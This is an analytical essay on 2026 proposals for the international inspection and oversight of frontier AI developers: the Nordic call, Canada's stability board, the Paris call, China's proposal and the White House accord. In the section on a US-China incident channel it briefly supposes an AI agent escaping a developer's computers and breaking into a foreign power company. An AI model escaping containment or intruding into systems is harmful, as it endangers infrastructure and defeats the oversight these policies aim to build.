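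States without a frontier developer have the easiest decision about whether to accept inspection, because they would learn whether the models they use are safe without opening a developer of their own to inspectors. They also have the weakest bargaining position, because they can't offer the United States or China an inspection of equal value. They can offer access to their markets, or admit inspectors to the data centres that foreign developers build on their land.

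Some of these states may have to accept inspection without gaining the right to inspect in return. The United States could sell advanced chips only to foreign data centres that accept inspection, much as it is negotiating inspection terms for Saudi nuclear sites. A country that wanted the chips would have good reason to agree, even if foreign inspectors could not enter the American laboratory whose models ran on them.

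## Which governments support an international body and which resist

More than twenty governments now want to explore an international institution that could set standards for frontier AI and help verify compliance. None of their joint statements says plainly that the institution could examine a company without going through its home government. The United States rejects an international regulator and relies on a promise by six American companies to hire outside auditors. China wants a global organisation whose members are states.

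| Initiative | Main supporters | Who would examine companies |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Norway, Finland, about 20 other countries and the European Commission | Independent evaluators; the new institution's part is undecided |
| Technology Stability Board | Canada | The board itself, in the AI minister's description |
| Paris call | France, five other countries and ten companies | Independent experts |
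| World AI Cooperation Organisation | China | Not specified |
| White House accord | The United States and six companies | Auditors whom the companies hire |

### The Norwegian-Finnish call

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched their initiative at UN headquarters on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The version the Dutch government published the next day listed 21 countries, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (2026).

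The call asks companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. A company could drop a testing rule it set for itself at any time, so making the tests mandatory would need laws that the text doesn't mention. The call asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models pass certain ability thresholds.

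An institution could enable verification by sending inspectors to Larkfield, by accrediting the firms that inspect it, or by collecting reports from State A. Anews reports that Støre compared the institution to the IAEA. This comparison suggests that the institution would deal with governments. The text's vague wording probably made it easier to sign. The same sentence could be acceptable both to the European Commission, which can already demand access to a company's models, and to governments that have never regulated a developer.

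UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call creates no agency, defines no thresholds and makes no tests compulsory. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Nearly all the developers that inspectors would want to visit are based in those six countries.

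### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada has proposed a more specific model. In mid-September, Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a global "technology stability" body, as CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports. He wants to base it on the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20, a group of large economies, set up the board in 2009 after the financial crisis. Its members are mainly finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. The board monitors the financial system and makes recommendations, but it was not established by treaty and its charter creates no legal obligations.

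Each year the Financial Stability Board publishes a list of about 30 banks whose failure could damage the world economy. It does not inspect the banks itself, but national regulators make them hold extra capital. An AI board could similarly put Larkfield on a list of developers that need extra testing and leave the tests to State A's regulator. This works only if the developer's home state has a regulator with the power to test, and the United States has none for frontier AI.

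Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has described a more ambitious role for the board. He said on 22 September that it would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Companies would then have to give the board early access to their models, which would come close to direct inspection.

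The two descriptions call for different institutions. A committee of officials with a few dozen staff can publish a list. To test unreleased models, the board would need engineers, secure computers and, for American models, probably the US government's permission. Carney's version is more likely to attract the United States and China because it requires so little of them.

Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that Solomon said on 3 December that the board had become more urgent, but that he didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether it would definitely exist. Uuk says the open letter urging the European Commission to use its full powers also asked EU leaders to support Canada's board.

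### France and the Paris call

France holds the G7 presidency in 2026, and its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, asked the other members to create a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), citing Politico Europe, reports that the United States wouldn't join a statement with the other six countries and asked them to wait for its own assessment. France published a summary in its own name on 20 October and planned to return to the talks in December.

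President Emmanuel Macron then gathered a wider group on 9 November. The leaders of Britain and Japan, the US Treasury secretary and executives from seven AI companies took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security.

Ten companies signed the declaration, three more than attended. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026) gives Canada's list of signatories, which includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, four non-profit groups, and the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan and the United States are not on the list. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the Chinese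 government had not signed either.

The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, especially for malicious use and loss of control. They would build on an existing network of national testing institutes, which the United States helped to found in 2024. They will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public directory. They also promised better early warnings of serious incidents and will study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

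The directory could be the most useful of these measures for countries without a testing institute, which could use it to compare developers. Its value would depend on who decides what counts as sensitive. If developers or their home states decide, they may leave out the worst results.

The Paris call comes closer to direct inspection than the September text because companies themselves promised to cooperate with independent experts. But it doesn't create an international inspectorate, and Libnanews (2026) points out that the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor sanctions.

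### British and European plans

Britain has the most experienced testing agency outside the United States, but it appears on neither list of signatories. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Stanciuc. Libnanews reports that he has offered AISI's expertise and wants to promote both international standards and the use of AI in areas such as cancer treatment.

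The United States and China belong to the G20, which gives Burnham's plan an advantage over the Paris group. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block an agreement. G20 leaders agreed to create the Financial Stability Board at a London summit, and a British presidency could plausibly secure a similar agreement on Carney's board. But Britain has reason to be cautious, because AISI needs continued access to American models and its difficulties in September showed how easily Washington can interfere.

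The European Commission has legal power over companies but little reach beyond Europe. EU officials renewed their push for a global agreement after Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November, hoping that a weaker President Trump would make one more likely. According to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report, von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but expected it to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, is pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN because incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders. An international body would help the Commission most with models that developers never sell in Europe.

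### China's proposal for an organisation of states

In July 2025, before the incidents of 2026, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation open to all states, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. China has presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share technology with developing countries, and has said little about examining companies. The EU puts more emphasis on involving people outside government. In its statement to the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on AI governance, it called the active involvement of "all relevant stakeholders" equally important (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

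China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. Under this principle, a Chinese developer with customers in Spain should answer the European Commission's questions. But Beijing could also cite sovereignty as a reason to keep foreign inspectors out of a laboratory in Hangzhou.

China also objects to small groups of countries that use AI rules to hold others back. An organisation open to all states would dilute American influence and give a voice to developing countries, many of which may prefer cheap Chinese models to strict inspections. In an American-led forum, China would probably have to accept rules written by its main rival.

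### The American alternative

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). A year earlier, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

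The White House's objections to the French proposal were more practical. An official told Politico Europe anonymously that the plan was vague and might create unnecessary bureaucracy. This criticism is partly fair, because supporters of an international institution have mostly put off deciding its powers, budget and thresholds. A country with several frontier developers has good reason to ask about those before agreeing.

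The US government has moved faster with its own companies. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for safety measures, CNA (2026) reports. By 31 December, the companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models. By then they must also announce how they will introduce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date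 to review whether they are complying.

The accord's early dates are a strength, since neither the September call nor the Paris call has led to a timetable for testing. The accord includes Google and Meta, which stayed out of the Paris call. If the auditors look at how models behave inside the companies, they could also examine unreleased models.

But foreign governments would have to take much of this on trust. The company hires the auditor, its board reviews compliance, and none of the steps agreed on 3 December would involve sending the findings abroad. The accord might still make later inspections easier, because the companies will have collected records and worked out rules for showing them to outsiders.

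Trump has also accepted some international contact. After his September summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China, as Axios and Reuters reported. Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

The channel could let one government warn the other that an AI agent had escaped from a developer's computers. That might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an American agent broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing suspected the US military. But each government would speak for its own companies, and the other would have no inspectors to check what it was told.

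### What the new Congress could change

The new Congress, which convenes in January 2027, can't make the president negotiate a treaty and would struggle to pass binding rules over his veto. But its committees, which Democrats will chair, can investigate without his approval. A committee could subpoena the audit reports that companies receive under the accord and publish parts of them. Foreign governments could then read evidence that no agreement entitles them to see. A company could fight the subpoena or try to negotiate its scope, so this wouldn't replace a regular arrangement for sharing results.

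Congress could also attach measures to bills that the president badly needs, such as the annual defence bill. One useful measure would let approved inspectors from allied countries see some controlled technology without a separate licence each time. The president could still veto the bill or tell officials to approve no inspectors, but the change would remove a legal obstacle before a more willing president took office.

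### Assurance, control and a single examiner

States without a frontier developer mainly want assurance about models they neither build nor control. Australia's prime minister signed the September call two days after his office heard about the Medicare breach. The Netherlands, which signed both the September and Paris calls, also worries about losing access to models. In August, the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), confirmed to parliament that Europeans had lost access to two Anthropic models because of an American decision they had no say in and no right to appeal. The Dutch AI strategy calls for less dependence on other countries and for international agreements on risks, according to NL Digital Government.

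An inspectorate could help with worries about whether an American model is well protected, but Washington could still cut off foreigners' access to it.

Countries can reduce both problems by using models that anyone can download, which a government can test without asking the developer or its home state. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI recommended adapting such models as one option on 22 November, the day before Barbados and the UN held an AI safety summit in Bridgetown. Using open models wouldn't protect a hospital from someone else's AI agent, so even a country that used only open models would have an interest in inspections abroad.

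States with frontier developers want control over secrets, the timing of releases and who gets the most capable models. They may also want inspections, but would prefer to have other countries' developers inspected. Governments with smaller AI industries have mixed interests. France would like to know more about American models but would have to open Mistral to the same tests. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment after the Paris meeting but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

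A developer may prefer one examiner to many. If twenty governments each tested a developer's four annual releases, the developer would face 80 tests a year. With one examiner that all twenty trusted, it would face four. But if the governments also kept their own tests, it would face 84, so companies have good reason to ask for mutual recognition before they support a new body.

Large companies may also hope to influence a single set of rules. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected in September when Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government to relax competition law so that companies could cooperate on safety. CityNews quotes Gomez's warning that a few Silicon Valley companies shouldn't set the bar and "pull up the ladder behind them". Cohere competes with Anthropic, but the concern is reasonable. A $600,000 audit is a small expense for Anthropic but could be a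 serious one for a new developer. Cohere later signed the Paris call, whose signatories include governments and smaller companies.

### What a company's signature is worth

Under the Paris call, developers of advanced models promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks. They also agreed to help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, to have a way to shut the models down, and to strengthen internal oversight.

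These are political promises, and signing them does not make a company party to a treaty. As with the voluntary reports to the OECD, inspectors gain no right of entry, and a company can back out without breaking a law. A company can probably keep the promise about independent experts by choosing the experts itself. OpenAI signed contracts with four evaluators a week after the Paris meeting, and those contracts might well be enough to meet that promise.

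A company's home government also keeps its veto. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although their government didn't, and so did Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain. A company can promise more openness than its government has accepted, but it can't share anything with a foreign expert that export controls forbid.

The French presidency presented the call as the first declaration to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. Companies had made similar promises to governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, said they would publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks within limits they had set. Several missed the deadline, and nobody could penalise them for it.

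A signature can still have legal effects if a company uses it to win customers. EU consumer law may treat a company as misleading the public if it advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks one of the commitments. But the commitment has to be firm and verifiable, and a general promise to help independent experts may be too loose. Someone who sued a developer over an attack by its AI agent might also cite the Paris call as evidence of the precautions the developer itself considered reasonable.

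The signatories could make the promise much easier to check without negotiating a treaty. Each company could name the models it will submit, the experts who will test them and the date by which the results will appear in the public directory.
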